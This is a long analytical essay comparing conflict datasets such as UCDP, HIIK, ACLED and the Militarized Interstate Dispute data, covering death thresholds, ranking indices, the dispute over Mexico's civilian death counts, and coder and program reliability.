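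Suppose that by June the clear events between a government and a rebel group add up to 18 deaths, and an event marked "Check Dyad" adds 12. Anyone who sums all the deaths in the file will get 30, which is above the threshold of 25, and conclude that the conflict is active. UCDP's provisional indicator counts only clear events, so it still shows the conflict as inactive.

If coders later find that another group carried out the doubtful attack, and nobody else dies, the year ends with 18 deaths and no active conflict. The yearly event data will then leave out the 18 confirmed deaths, unless the same two parties reached 25 in some other year. Totals can also rise, because coders search more sources before the yearly release and add events they had missed.

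A battle that lasts from 30 January to 2 February appears in the monthly files for both January and February, so a user who adds the files together will count its deaths twice.

UCDP revises its yearly figures after publishing them and keeps a public history of the changes. In its 2026 release, it removed two Somali conflicts from the list for 2024. It added Turkey's conflict over government to the list for 1995 in its 2019 release, then removed it in 2022.

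Revisions can also change a conflict's level. In the nine yearly releases from 2018 to 2026, UCDP changed a conflict's level for a particular year nine times, each time from minor to war. For example, it did not classify Rwanda's 1997 conflict as a war until its 2023 release. Nine cases are not many, and changes in the list of parties may explain some of them. UCDP raised Yemen's 2009 conflict to a war in the same release that added the Houthi movement as a party. Still, one would expect this pattern if cautious coders start with low figures and better sources appear later.

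### The level that UCDP dropped

UCDP's dataset once had an "intermediate" level between minor conflict and war. A conflict was intermediate if it had killed fewer than 1,000 people in the current year but more than 1,000 since it began, so the label depended partly on deaths in earlier years.

A new conflict that killed 900 people in its first year would have been classed as minor. An old one that killed 30 people that same year and 1,500 over its whole history would have been classed as intermediate, even though the new one was 30 times as deadly that year. According to Pettersson, many users misread the three levels as an ordinal scale. The mistake was easy to make because "intermediate" normally means something between two extremes.

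UCDP reduced the three levels to two in its 2006 release, so the level now describes only the current year. A separate yes-or-no variable records whether a conflict has killed more than 1,000 people since it began. Users can still find the old intermediate cases by combining the two variables.

### How many wars there are

For 2024, UCDP initially reported 61 state-based conflicts, including 11 wars, while HIIK counted 27 wars. In 2025, UCDP's total rose to 65 state-based conflicts in 35 countries, with about 245,000 battle-related deaths, according to PRIO. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that the number of international conflicts doubled to eight. HIIK counted 28 wars in 2025.

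HIIK counts more wars than UCDP, mainly because a single month of severe violence can qualify a conflict as a war and because deaths are only one of its five indicators. HIIK can also call fighting between two non-state groups a war, whereas UCDP's two levels apply only to conflicts that involve a government.

HIIK rates the 2025 fighting between Cambodia and Thailand a war. Under UCDP's rule, it is a minor conflict if the death toll is the 204 that HIIK reports. UCDP would have to count almost five times as many deaths to rate it a war, and the number of refugees would not affect the rating.

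The two organisations also divide violence into conflicts differently. HIIK attributes at least 1,067 deaths in 2025 to Pakistan's conflict with Islamist militants. If all were battle-related, the total would just exceed UCDP's threshold of 1,000 for war. But UCDP's list for 2021 has two conflicts, one over Pakistan's government and one with Islamic State. If UCDP divided the 2025 deaths the same way and assigned at least 68 of the 1,067 to the conflict with Islamic State, the larger conflict would fall below 1,000.

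### Fixed rules and flickering conflicts

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that they make comparison possible. Högbladh describes the event data as a tool for comparing patterns and trends, not for giving the fullest picture of any one conflict. If coders could lower the threshold whenever a case seemed important, famous conflicts would qualify more easily than obscure ones. And if UCDP changed its thresholds every few years, users could not tell a rise in violence from a change in the rules.

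With a fixed rule, critics can also see exactly what they are rejecting. *What Is Civil War?*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that researchers can hardly define civil war without ad hoc rules for when it starts and ends, and that their results vary widely with the definition. If every rule is somewhat arbitrary, it is better to have one that everyone can read and apply.

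The main objection is that a yearly threshold can count small or slow conflicts in some years and not others. Pettersson gives the example of fighting that kills 30 people. The conflict is active that year if they die between June and September, but it is active in neither year if they die between November and February, with fewer than 25 deaths on each side of New Year. Slow conflicts can also enter the data late. The fighting over Eritrea caused its first battle deaths in September 1961, but UCDP did not record 25 deaths in a single year until 1964.

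The conflict over Casamance, a region of Senegal, shows how often a conflict can drop in and out of the active list. UCDP's 2007 release listed it as active in 1990, 1992–93, 1995, 1997–2001 and 2003. UCDP's codebook on how conflicts end treats an episode as over when an active year is followed by one with fewer than 25 deaths. Casamance therefore had five episodes in 14 years, although the dispute continued throughout.

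This does little harm to a count of active conflicts worldwide, but it can badly mislead a researcher studying how wars end, who might credit a ceasefire with ending a conflict whose deaths had only fallen from 26 to 24 a year. PRIO's *Onset and Duration of Intrastate Conflict* partly remedies this with versions of the data that require two, five or eight inactive years before renewed fighting counts as a new outbreak. These cutoffs create their own boundary cases. When UCDP removed 2001 from the Casamance record in its 2026 release, the gap before 2003 grew from one year to two, so the fighting in 2003 could count as a new outbreak under the shortest cutoff.

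Researchers can avoid the problem with New Year by using the dates of individual events to count deaths over any 12 months. The yearly event data also include the quiet years of any dyad that has reached 25 deaths at least once, but they omit conflicts that never reach the threshold. Fighting that kills 20 people a year for 30 years would kill 600 people without appearing in the yearly data.

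## ACLED's ranked levels and its dispute with Uppsala over Mexico

Fighting that kills 20 people a year falls below UCDP's threshold, but ACLED would record every incident. ACLED's codebook sets no minimum number of deaths, so a gunfight that hurts nobody still counts as an event. Coders record when and where each event happened, who took part, what kind of violence it was and how many deaths the sources report. They leave it to users of the data to group events into wars or conflicts.

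ACLED assigns levels afterwards, and to countries. Its president, Clionadh Raleigh, doubts that deaths alone can measure intensity. ACLED's *A fixation on death tolls can be a fatal distraction* (2023) summarises her argument that death tolls are usually the least accurate measure of violence, and that conflict affects far more people than it kills. Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, for example, over 60 percent of Palestinian territory had high levels of violence, although relatively few people had died.

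### Four rankings and an average

ACLED publishes its Conflict Index every December. ACLED's *About the Conflict Index* lists four indicators, which cover the previous 12 months.

| Indicator | What ACLED measures |
|---|---|
| Deadliness | reported deaths from political violence |
| Danger | violent events that target civilians |
| Diffusion | share of the country's 10-by-10-kilometre squares with at least 10 violent events |
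| Fragmentation | number of active non-state armed groups |

ACLED ranks more than 240 countries and territories on each indicator, averages each country's four ranks, and ranks the countries by that average. The top 10 are "extreme", the next 20 are "high" and the next 20 are "turbulent". The rest are "low/inactive".

Ranks show order without distance, so averaging them has the problem Stevens described. ACLED recorded over 28,000 deaths in Ukraine in 2022 and over 19,000 in Myanmar, which ranked second. Mexico, ranked fourth, had about 1,000 more deaths than Yemen, ranked fifth. Each pair is one rank apart, but the first gap in deaths is about nine times as large as the second.

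A country's average also depends on what happens in other countries. Suppose countries A and B are the two candidates for tenth place, the last rank labelled "extreme". Two other countries rank between them on danger, then become safer and drop below both.

| | Deadliness | Danger | Diffusion | Fragmentation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 10 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| B, before | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10.75 |
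| A, after | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| B, after | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10.75 |

B is "extreme" before the change and A is "extreme" after it. Nothing has happened in either country.

The Philippines was a boundary case in the 2025 index. BusinessWorld's *ACLED: Philippines slips in Conflict Index* reports that the country fell two places to 31st out of 244, which changed its level from "high" to "turbulent". It had been 29th, so a fall of one place would have left it at "high". Violence in the Philippines may have declined, or two other countries may have overtaken it while its own violence stayed the same or grew. Readers can't tell from the new level which happened. A country could also fall 19 places, from 11th to 30th, and stay at "high".

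ACLED also fixes the number of "extreme" countries at ten every year. Ten countries would still be "extreme" if most of the world's wars ended, and no country would change level if every country's figures doubled on all four indicators. ACLED presents the index as a way to find out how much conflict there is in the world and whether it is getting worse. The levels can't help answer either question, though the event and death counts behind the index can.

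### The criteria of January 2023

The first version of the index worked differently. In ACLED's *Conflict Index Results* (2023), published that January, a country had to meet a criterion on each indicator:

- **Deadliness:** more deaths than the mean for all countries.
- **Danger:** more attacks on civilians per 100,000 people than the median country.
- **Diffusion:** at least one province or similar region with an average of 1.5 or more violent events a week.
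- **Fragmentation:** a number of armed groups within the top 80 percent of counts.

A country's severity was "limited" if it met one criterion, "moderate" if it met two, "high" if it met three and "extreme" if it met all four. Forty-six countries and territories met at least one, of which seven were "extreme" and 12, including the Philippines, were "high". The Philippines was "high" in January 2023 because it met three criteria, whereas in the edition before it became "turbulent" it was "high" because it ranked 29th.

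This system let the number of countries at each level rise or fall, so the levels could show a worldwide change. ACLED compared 2018 with 2022 and found that 14 countries had moved to a more severe level and 13 to a less severe one.

However, some of the criteria were relative too. ACLED recorded over 145,500 deaths in 2022, spread across 165 countries and territories with political violence. If ACLED took the mean over all 165, the deadliness criterion was about 880 deaths. Without the 28,000 deaths in Ukraine, the mean would have been about 710, and a country with 800 deaths would have met the criterion with no change in its own violence. Only the diffusion criterion had a fixed threshold.

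Counting the criteria each country met also produced odd results. Ukraine had more violent events and deaths than any other country in 2022, but ACLED rated it only "high" and rated Colombia "extreme". Ukraine probably missed the criterion for fragmentation, since most of the fighting was between two national armies. ACLED wanted the index to identify conflicts that are hard to resolve as well as deadly ones, and conflicts with many competing armed groups are harder to settle. But a reader who sees "extreme severity" is unlikely to guess that a huge war between two states can be rated lower.

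### What a ranking is good for

Ranking suits decisions about how to divide a limited resource. An aid agency with ten emergency teams needs to choose ten countries, however violent the year is. Ranking also means ACLED doesn't have to decide how many deaths are as serious as one more armed group. The ranks would also be correct if news reports missed the same share of violence everywhere, but reporting is much better in some countries than in others, so this advantage is limited.

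A ranking is a poor basis for a duty that should begin once violence passes a certain point. If a donor promises to help every "extreme" country, it has promised to help ten countries, regardless of how many need help.

ACLED tracks changes over time with a score that has no upper limit. The *Weekly Conflict Index* takes the square root of each indicator, raises that root to the power of a weight, and adds the four results. The weights are 0.35 for deadliness, 0.25 for danger, and 0.20 each for diffusion and fragmentation. A country's score can rise even if its rank stays the same, so users can compare a country with its own past.

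The formula strongly compresses large differences, though. A square root is a power of 0.5, so deaths enter the score raised to the power of 0.175. If deaths double, the deadliness part of the score rises by only about 13 percent, and if they increase tenfold, by about 50 percent. This keeps one very deadly war from outweighing the other indicators, but it also means that a small rise in the score can reflect a large rise in killing.

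### Which gang killings count

ACLED has no minimum number of deaths, but it counts violence only if it is political, not ordinary crime. Gang killings are often hard to classify this way. According to ACLED's *Gang Violence*, a gang's attack on a mayor or a journalist counts in every country. Other gang violence counts only in countries where gangs challenge public safety and the state's control.

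ACLED uses eight indicators to decide whether a country's gang violence counts, and a country qualifies if it meets at least five. Two have numerical cutoffs, one of 10 percent for gangs' share of overall violence and one of 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people. Others depend on researchers' judgement, such as whether gangs have links with politicians or control large cities. ACLED assessed 51 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean and included 12, one of which is Mexico. If a local drug gang shoots a bystander, the killing can therefore count in Jamaica but not in Costa Rica.

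ACLED describes Puerto Rico as a boundary case. Its homicide rate is close to the cutoff and gangs have no clear control of territory, but ACLED included it because of public killings, links between gangs and politicians, and the large share of violence that gangs commit. Colombia meets most of the indicators, and ACLED is still working to add the country's gang violence to the data.

These decisions can also affect other countries' levels. ACLED added Ecuador's gang violence in 2025. If a change like that moves one country up the ranking, it can push another down a level, even if violence hasn't changed in either.

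### An earlier comparison

Researchers at Uppsala have criticised ACLED's data for years. Eck's *In Data We Trust?* (2012) compared ACLED with Uppsala's UCDP dataset for Africa from 1997 to 2010. ACLED had 34,742 violent events and UCDP had 11,418. A large gap makes sense, since ACLED included events without deaths and events with unidentified attackers. ACLED also split long battles by day, so a report of three weeks of fighting became 21 events in ACLED but one in UCDP. But differences in definitions can't explain why UCDP had about three times as many events as ACLED in Algeria (2,371 against 798).

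Eck then checked the coding of all violent events for Algeria in 1997 and Burundi in 2000 against the descriptions in each dataset.

| Events with at least one problem | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1997 | 52% | 5% |
| Burundi, 2000 | 25% | 2% |

Most of ACLED's errors concerned location. Coders often gave a town's coordinates as exact when the report mentioned only the area around it. In one case, they confused two places in Burundi called Musumba and put an attack about 150 kilometres from where it happened.

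Eck belonged to the same department as UCDP and checked only two countries for one year each. ACLED now describes several stages of internal review, so the error rates may be much lower today. But errors like these would still matter for the index, because diffusion depends on how many events fall in each 10-kilometre square. If coders assign vague reports to the nearest town, that town's square can reach ten events even if fewer happened there. A single three-week battle would also bring a square to ten if coders still record each day as a separate event.

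Eck's broader criticism was that ACLED sacrificed clarity about what counted as conflict for wider coverage. For example, ACLED included under "violence against civilians" a raid in Burundi in which rebels stole about 51 cows and shot another 17. Eck accepted that UCDP's stricter rules exclude many real events, and advised researchers to choose between the datasets according to their research question.

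### The Mexico figures

The dispute became much sharper in 2023, when Raleigh and two other ACLED researchers, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke, published a comparison of four datasets. Their main example was Mexico, whose government had already protested against a 2017 ranking. ACLED had identified Mexico as the most dangerous place in the world for civilians. It had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths there in 2021, more than 81 percent of all the deaths it recorded there. The three researchers wrote that UCDP had recorded only 28 civilian deaths.

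They blamed UCDP's definitions. Many of the gangs that kill civilians in Mexico hide their identity, and journalists who name them risk being killed. ACLED attributed over 95 percent of the attacks on civilians that year to unnamed groups. They argued that a dataset requiring a named attacker will miss this violence and give governments an excuse to play it down.

Öberg replied that the figure of 28 covered only one-sided violence, in which a government or a named group deliberately kills civilians, and was not UCDP's count of all civilian deaths. UCDP's codebook allows for civilian deaths in all three types of violence and has a column for victims whose status is unknown.

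| Deaths in Mexico, 2021 | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | about 8,320 | almost 19,000 |
| Identified as civilians | 6,739 | 110 |
| Identified as gang members | not given | 262 |
| Status unknown | not given | more than 18,000 |

Öberg worked out ACLED's total from the 81 percent because he had refused to accept the user agreement required to download the data. The agreement had at one time banned uses that might "defame ACLED", but ACLED softened the wording in October 2023.

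UCDP's figures are compatible with anywhere from 110 to about 18,500 civilian deaths, depending on who the unknown victims were, so they don't contradict ACLED's 6,739. Öberg is right that the original article's main text presented 28 as the number of civilian deaths in UCDP's data, and most readers would have taken it that way. The article did explain in a footnote that the 28 came from one-sided violence, and it gave UCDP's total of 18,812 deaths.

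### Definitions, sources and doubtful victims

The figure of 28 is so low because the definition of one-sided violence excludes killings such as the murder of a shopkeeper by an unnamed gang. But from the definitions alone, we would expect ACLED to record more deaths than UCDP, and it records fewer than half as many.

One of ACLED's smaller rules may account for part of that gap. In its guide to coding Mexico, ACLED (2023) tells coders to assume that an attacker acted alone if the source does not say how many attackers there were. They then leave the killing out unless the victim was a political figure or there are signs of a gang, such as a written message, a decapitation or a drive-by shooting. ACLED acknowledges that lone hitmen regularly kill for larger groups, but considers such murders almost impossible to distinguish from personal disputes. The rule keeps ordinary murders out of the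 data, and probably some cartel murders too.

Differences in sources are a less likely explanation. ACLED's researchers check about 60 sources on Mexico each week and take about two-thirds of events from national outlets such as *El Universal*, *La Jornada* and *Milenio*. UCDP's current source list for Mexico includes all three, along with regional newspapers and Spanish-language searches for words such as "decapitated". Both projects also depend on journalists who have good reason not to investigate gangs closely. This fits Öberg and Yilmaz's finding that sourcing was not the main cause of the differences in the cases they re-examined.

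The largest difference in the civilian figures seems to come from how coders treat victims who may not have been civilians. Suppose gunmen kill a man in a city where two cartels are fighting, and the newspaper gives only his name and age. A UCDP coder who links the killing to that fight can record the victim's status as unknown. ACLED has one column for deaths and another that marks whether the event targeted civilians, so its coder has to classify the event as a whole. If the coder treats the man as a civilian, his death is added to the civilian total, which doesn't show that his status was uncertain.

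ACLED's approach produces a usable figure, and most of the victims may well have been civilians. UCDP's approach stays closer to what the sources show, but anyone who adds up its civilian column will get 110 and might conclude that Mexico's gangs hardly ever kill civilians. The clearest solution would be to publish a range, with the identified civilians as the minimum and the unknown victims added for the maximum. For Mexico that range would be enormous, which fairly reflects the evidence.

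### Broad and narrow definitions

The case for ACLED's broad definition is strongest where violence has serious political effects but kills few people. In Madagascar, attackers assassinated at least four mayors in 2020, and UCDP has no record of the killings because they did not meet its criteria. More than half of the 93,700 violent events that ACLED recorded worldwide in 2021 had no reported deaths. Raleigh and colleagues also argue that violence has changed since the Cold War, with much of it now committed by militias that want to influence a government, and that a definition designed around rebels who want to replace the government will miss them.

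Öberg defends stable definitions because they make trends comparable, which is why UCDP keeps its thresholds fixed. He also argues that different kinds of violence have different causes, so a study of civil war that includes gang murders and election riots may find no clear cause for any of them.

ACLED's defenders could point out that users can filter out events they don't need, which works for some purposes because the data distinguish battles from riots and rebels from militias. But ACLED does not record what the parties are fighting over, so a user can't reliably separate a war for independence from a war for control of the government. UCDP does record this for state-based conflicts, but filtering can't add cases that its data leave out, such as the mayors of Madagascar. A broad dataset is therefore more useful for warning of new kinds of violence, and a narrow one for studying the causes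 of civil war.

Some of the examples in the dispute had little to do with definitions. Raleigh and colleagues wrote that UCDP's data contained no violence by Pokot militias in Kenya, although ACLED had recorded about 600 deaths between 1997 and 2020. Öberg replied that UCDP had recorded nine conflicts between the Pokot and other ethnic groups, with more than 25 deaths in each of 18 years and over twice as many deaths in total as ACLED. The two totals may cover partly different violence, since most of ACLED's deaths came from attacks on civilians and UCDP's from fighting between groups. But Raleigh and colleagues were wrong that UCDP had no data on Pokot violence.

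Öberg submitted his reply to the journal that published the original article. By his account, the ACLED researchers wrote a response, two reviewers saw both texts, and both recommended publishing his. The editor declined on the grounds that the reply did not challenge the article's core premises. UCDP published the reply in 2025. The ACLED researchers' response appears to be unpublished, so their answer on Mexico and the Pokot is not publicly known.

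Öberg also pointed out that ACLED, despite its broad definition, had overlooked a very large war. ACLED's review of 2022 did not list the fighting between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front among the year's deadliest conflicts. UCDP attributes over 162,000 deaths to it that year, more than ACLED recorded worldwide. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Öberg took UCDP's figure from a 2024 publication and ACLED had to write its review soon after the year ended. But the January 2023 index put Ethiopia at "moderate", the same level as Jamaica, and deadliness was only one of its four criteria, so even with 162,000 deaths on record, Ethiopia could have risen by at most one level, to "high".

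## How often coders disagree about the same material

ACLED and UCDP reached different totals for Mexico under different rules. Coders can also disagree when they use the same rules and documents, but few conflict projects have published a test of how often they do. In the published tests, coders often disagreed about which events the documents contained, even before classifying them.

### Coders who find different events

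For a project published in 2011, Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen had coders read the UN Secretary-General's reports on peacekeeping operations and record events related to governance. *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, Demarest and Langer's 2019 review of errors in conflict data, reports that only 18 to 41 percent of the relevant events were identified by both coders when they worked separately. The coders read the same reports, so missing sources can't explain the disagreement.

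A rough calculation gives an estimate of how much each coder missed. If each coder independently finds a share p of all the relevant events, both find p² of the events and at least one finds 2p − p². If the 18 to 41 percent is a share of the events that at least one coder found, p lies between about 31 and 58 percent. The true share is probably lower, because coders tend to overlook the same minor events, and nobody counts an event that both have missed.

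Protest researchers have found more overlap, but still not much. In a study of newspapers in four Western European countries, both coders registered around 60 percent of protest events. In a follow-up project, the figure was about 70 percent.

Researchers usually calculate kappa only on the events that both coders found, so it doesn't measure how often one coder misses an event that the other finds. Suppose two coders find 100 events between them, of which they share 30, and they give 27 of those 30 the same level. They agree on 90 percent of the shared events, but on only 27 percent of all the events. The kappas that Demarest and Langer collected for type of event, actors, deaths and causes were "substantial" on the usual scale. Scores on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, were below 0.77. Coders can get scores like these even if they miss a large part of the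 record.

The peacekeeping researchers responded by having team leaders highlight the relevant events for assistants to code. In the second stage of the project, two coders covered all the reports on the Central African Republic and 93 percent of those on Angola. They covered only 28 percent of the reports on Burundi and 24 percent of those on the Democratic Republic of Congo, so agreement for these two countries was measured on a much smaller share of the material.

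Highlighting makes the assistants' work more consistent, but it also hides part of the original problem, because if a team leader overlooks an event, both assistants will leave it out and their work will still match.

Missed events matter for any scale that adds up deaths. If one HIIK coder finds reports of 65 deaths in a region-month and another misses an attack that killed 10 of those people, their totals will fall on different sides of the 60-death threshold, even though they agree about every event they both read.

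### The dispute over disputes between states

The Correlates of War project, which made 1,000 battle deaths the usual threshold for war, also keeps a dataset of Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID). It covers cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Each dispute gets a hostility level: no militarised action (1), threat of force (2), display of force (3), use of force (4) or war (5).

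For *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* (2016), Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking the cases against the historical record and the project's own rules. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10 percent of the dataset, because they could find no militarised incident or the dispute already appeared elsewhere in the data. They linked 75 disputes to other cases and could not find 19 in the historical record. They proposed major changes to 234 of the remaining disputes and minor changes to 1,009.

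Their list later grew. Miller's *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* describes a version that removes 373 disputes, or almost 15 percent, and makes major changes to another 34 percent of the data. That is far more than the earlier 234 disputes, but the later version also covers more years and counts changes to hostility levels, outcomes and settlements as major, while the 2016 summary lists only dispute years, fatality levels and participants.

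Glenn Palmer and three colleagues, who maintain the dataset, replied in *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020). They accepted about 76 percent of the recommended drops and merges. But they argued that some findings had reversed because of how the critics redid the studies, and that the remaining differences were rare and modest.

The critics, Gibler and colleagues, had already conceded that their corrections should not change what researchers believe about why disputes between states begin. But the corrections did substantially change the results of three studies, on how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether the target responds with force.

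Neither side conceded the remaining points. Miller, Gibler and Little answered that Palmer's team had reviewed only a minority of the changes, left more than 10,000 changed values unexamined and made substantial errors in both of its re-analyses (summarised in *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement*, 2021). Palmer's team defended its methods and results in a two-page rejoinder, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020), and argued that the critics' claims about the error rate needed context.

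The 76 percent does not measure intercoder agreement, because Palmer's team knew what the critics had proposed and why, and the critics had picked out cases they thought were wrong. Still, the team was responsible for the dataset and accepted three-quarters of the proposed deletions and mergers, so the original coding clearly had serious problems. Scholars' earlier queries had less success. According to the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the project investigated queries about nearly 150 disputes before a 2007 update and changed 74. It attributed most of the rejected queries to misread coding rules.

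The rule for telling an "attack" from a "clash" remained in dispute even after years of correspondence. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, Gibler and Miller (2023) define an attack as fighting that one side clearly started, and a clash as fighting in which nobody can tell who started it. They took this definition from the 1984 article that introduced the dataset, because they found the later manuals ambiguous. They say the dataset's current managers had not known of the 1984 definition.

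An attack and a clash both count as hostility level 4, so the choice between them doesn't affect the level. But it can change whether a dispute counts as reciprocated, which matters to researchers who study when states fight back. Suppose state A ambushes state B's soldiers, who shoot back. If the coder records an attack by A, B has no recorded militarised action, so the dispute counts as unreciprocated despite the return fire. If the coder can't tell who started it and records a clash, both states are recorded as acting, so the dispute counts as reciprocated.

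A dispute's level can depend on how a coder combines its incidents. The Correlates of War Project notes that a dispute can reach level 5 even if none of its incidents does, because repeated uses of force can accumulate into a war. The version of the data that splits disputes into pairs of states missed some of these cases until the 2007 update.

Gibler and Miller also warn users not to treat the hostility levels as ordinal. For example, the codebook places a nuclear alert at level 3 and a seizure at level 4, but it is far from obvious that every seizure is more hostile than a nuclear alert. Coders could therefore agree on every level and still produce a misleading ranking of hostility.

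### What the three conflict datasets publish

HIIK, UCDP and ACLED do not appear to publish figures for intercoder agreement. Demarest and Langer point out that many datasets on conflict in developing countries report none, although communication researchers treat intercoder agreement tests as a basic requirement when they analyse news.

All three rely on review instead. UCDP's procedure is the most detailed, with weekly meetings, automatic tests and checks by a project leader. Högbladh adds that UCDP piloted its coding rules in the summer of 2009. She acknowledges that coders may still differ in how they interpret the codes for date and place precision, but her account of quality assurance gives no figure for how often they do.

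Unlike an agreement test alone, review can correct errors before publication. But, as with HIIK's reviews, readers can't tell from the published value whether the first coder and the reviewer disagreed. A reviewer who sees the first coder's answer may also accept it just because it looks reasonable, and won't notice a missed event without going back to the sources.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group measures agreement between its coders, as it explains in *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)*. Demarest and Langer suggest that testing agreement on 5 to 10 percent of the data is enough. They advise testing throughout a project, since a bad result at the end could force the team to recode everything. HIIK could have two volunteers separately score one region-month in twenty before anyone reviews the scores.

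HIIK would also need to keep the reports behind each score. Its coders combine many reports into one monthly rating, so two coders could choose different levels because one missed a report, counted the same attack twice or graded the destruction more severely. UCDP codes individual events, which makes the source of a disagreement easier to trace.

Coders who read the same news reports can agree perfectly and still repeat their errors and miss any events the reports left out. UCDP's data on Afghanistan can be checked against US military records released by WikiLeaks. The political scientist Nils Weidmann compared the two and found that, for most events, the military's casualty figure fell between UCDP's low and high estimates. That is encouraging, but only for events that reached the news. Demarest and Langer, summarizing such comparisons, report that international news covered only 28.5 percent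 of the lethal events in military data.

### Programs as coders

A program applies its rules the same way every time, and Schrodt and Yonamine (2012), in *Automated Coding of Very Large Scale Political Event Data*, argue that human coders set a low standard for it to meet. They estimate that human coders sustain 70 percent accuracy at most, an informed guess based on experience and anecdotal reports from several projects. They also report that VRA, a company that made coding software, tried to get human coders to converge but never published results, apparently because the coders came nowhere near a consensus. Schrodt and Yonamine developed automated coding systems, so they had an interest in finding human coding unreliable.

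Human coding is harder when the categories are more detailed. In one cited test, accuracy was between 25 and 50 percent for detailed event categories and between 55 and 70 percent for broad ones. A scale with more levels can therefore convey more information but be less reliable.

Researchers judged the early programs by how well they matched human coders. In a 2003 test, VRA's software found 93 percent of the relevant events, about as many as human coders did, but only 23 percent of what it selected was relevant. A system from 2015 found around 90 percent of relevant events, and around half of its selections were relevant. These figures don't show how well current language models would perform, since those models can work from a whole codebook and a whole article. But in tests of language models, as in the earlier tests, the human labels may be wrong.

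Suppose human coders decide correctly whether an event belongs in a dataset 70 percent of the time, and a program makes its mistakes independently of theirs. If the program's accuracy is a, the two match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

If the human coders are wrong in 30 percent of cases, a perfect program would agree with them only 70 percent of the time. A program with 80 percent accuracy would score 62 percent, so raising its accuracy from 80 to 100 percent would add just eight points to its score. A program that had learned to copy the humans' mistakes could score 100 percent, higher than the perfect program, and still be wrong in 30 percent of cases.

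Some mismatches come from different coding rules, not from errors. ACLED's 2017 codebook converted "dozens" of deaths to 12, while UCDP enters 24. If a language model follows UCDP's rule, its counts will differ from ACLED's for such reports even if it reads them correctly.

A fairer test would have several people code the same material separately, then compare how often the program agrees with each of them to how often they agree with one another. If the program differs from coders who all agree, it is probably wrong. When the coders disagree, the researcher needs someone to check the sources and decide, or has to accept that the codebook allows more than one answer. Running the program twice is not a substitute, because it can repeat the same mistake.

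### Near and far from the thresholds

One might expect coders to disagree mostly about boundary cases. If they have read about the same events and differ only in their estimates, the arithmetic supports this. Suppose each coder's estimate of a month's deaths varies around the true toll, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 10 of it. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, two coders will place the month on opposite sides of a threshold this often:

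| Distance of true toll from threshold | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 50% |
| 10 deaths | 27% |
| 20 deaths | 4% |
| 30 deaths | 0.3% |

The original MID dataset sorted military deaths into classes, with one class ending at 25 and the next beginning at 26. Gibler and Miller explain that when a dispute had probably killed between 20 and 30 soldiers, coders often had to enter the value as missing because they could not tell which class was right. A range of 40 to 50 deaths was just as uncertain, but coders could enter a value if both figures fell in the same class. Gibler and Miller replaced the classes with a minimum and a maximum, so users can see that the toll was between 20 and 30 and keep the case.

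The two neurologists who classified multiple sclerosis patients fit the pattern too, since most of their disagreements were between neighbouring classes.

But many of the worst errors have nothing to do with thresholds. Schrodt and Yonamine mention that COPDAB, an early hand-coded dataset of international events, missed the Korean War. Gibler and colleagues found no evidence that 19 disputes had happened at all, so these were not close calls about the level of hostility. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* re-examined 95 wars in another Correlates of War dataset and found that more than 30 percent needed at least one correction. The corrections concerned whether the war existed, who took part, who started it and how it ended, and only the first of these bears on a threshold.

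So disagreement clusters near thresholds only once coders are working from the same events. A project that double-codes only its boundary cases will miss the omissions, the duplicates and the invented disputes, so it should also double-code some apparently clear cases.

Checking only one side of a threshold also creates a bias. UCDP searches further when a few more deaths would make a conflict active, but Högbladh describes no equivalent search for conflicts just above 25 deaths. The extra searches correct some undercounts, which is useful because UCDP's figures are cautious, though they will also tend to move more conflicts above the threshold than below it.

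### Random error and rare wars

Random coding mistakes cancel out in an average if errors in both directions are equally large and common, but they don't cancel out when coders sort cases into levels and one level is rare. Researchers often treat unreliable coding as a minor problem because they assume that random mistakes cancel out and only make estimates less precise.

If 100 of 1,000 region-months are wars and a coder has a 10 percent chance of misclassifying each month, the coder will on average recognise 90 of the wars but also label 90 of the other 900 months as wars. The dataset will then have 180 wars instead of 100, and half of them will be false, even though the coder has no tendency to exaggerate.

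The same errors make any relationship a researcher looks for appear weaker. Suppose peacekeepers are present in 60 percent of the months of true war and 20 percent of the other months. In the coder's data, they will be present in 40 percent of the months labelled "war" and about 20 percent of the rest. The difference falls from 40 percentage points to about 20, and a researcher might conclude that the UN responds much less to the severity of violence than it really does.

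Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen found in their own data that poor coding could produce systematic errors and even biased conclusions. When they separated the better coders from the worse ones, the better coders' data left less unexplained variation in their statistical models and largely reproduced the results of an earlier study. That study used only data from the second stage of the same project, so reproducing its results was not a fully independent check.

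Errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. *How and How Much Does Expert Error Matter?*, which concerns country experts' ratings of discrimination, warns that differences in experts' reliability and in how they understand a scale may be related to the outcomes researchers want to explain. UCDP's coders typically follow the same countries for years, which helps keep each country's record consistent. But if one coder is stricter than the others, that strictness will look like a difference between countries.

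A change in a dataset's sources can look like a historical trend. Gibler and Miller report that after the MID project began collecting cases from news stories, its coders were four times less likely to record a victory and ten times less likely to record that one side had yielded. At least part of this decline probably came from the method, because the news searches were designed to find the start of disputes and the project made no comparable effort to find out how they ended. Coding more disputes the same way would not have removed this error. States may also have become less successful at coercing each other.

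### Estimating each coder's thresholds

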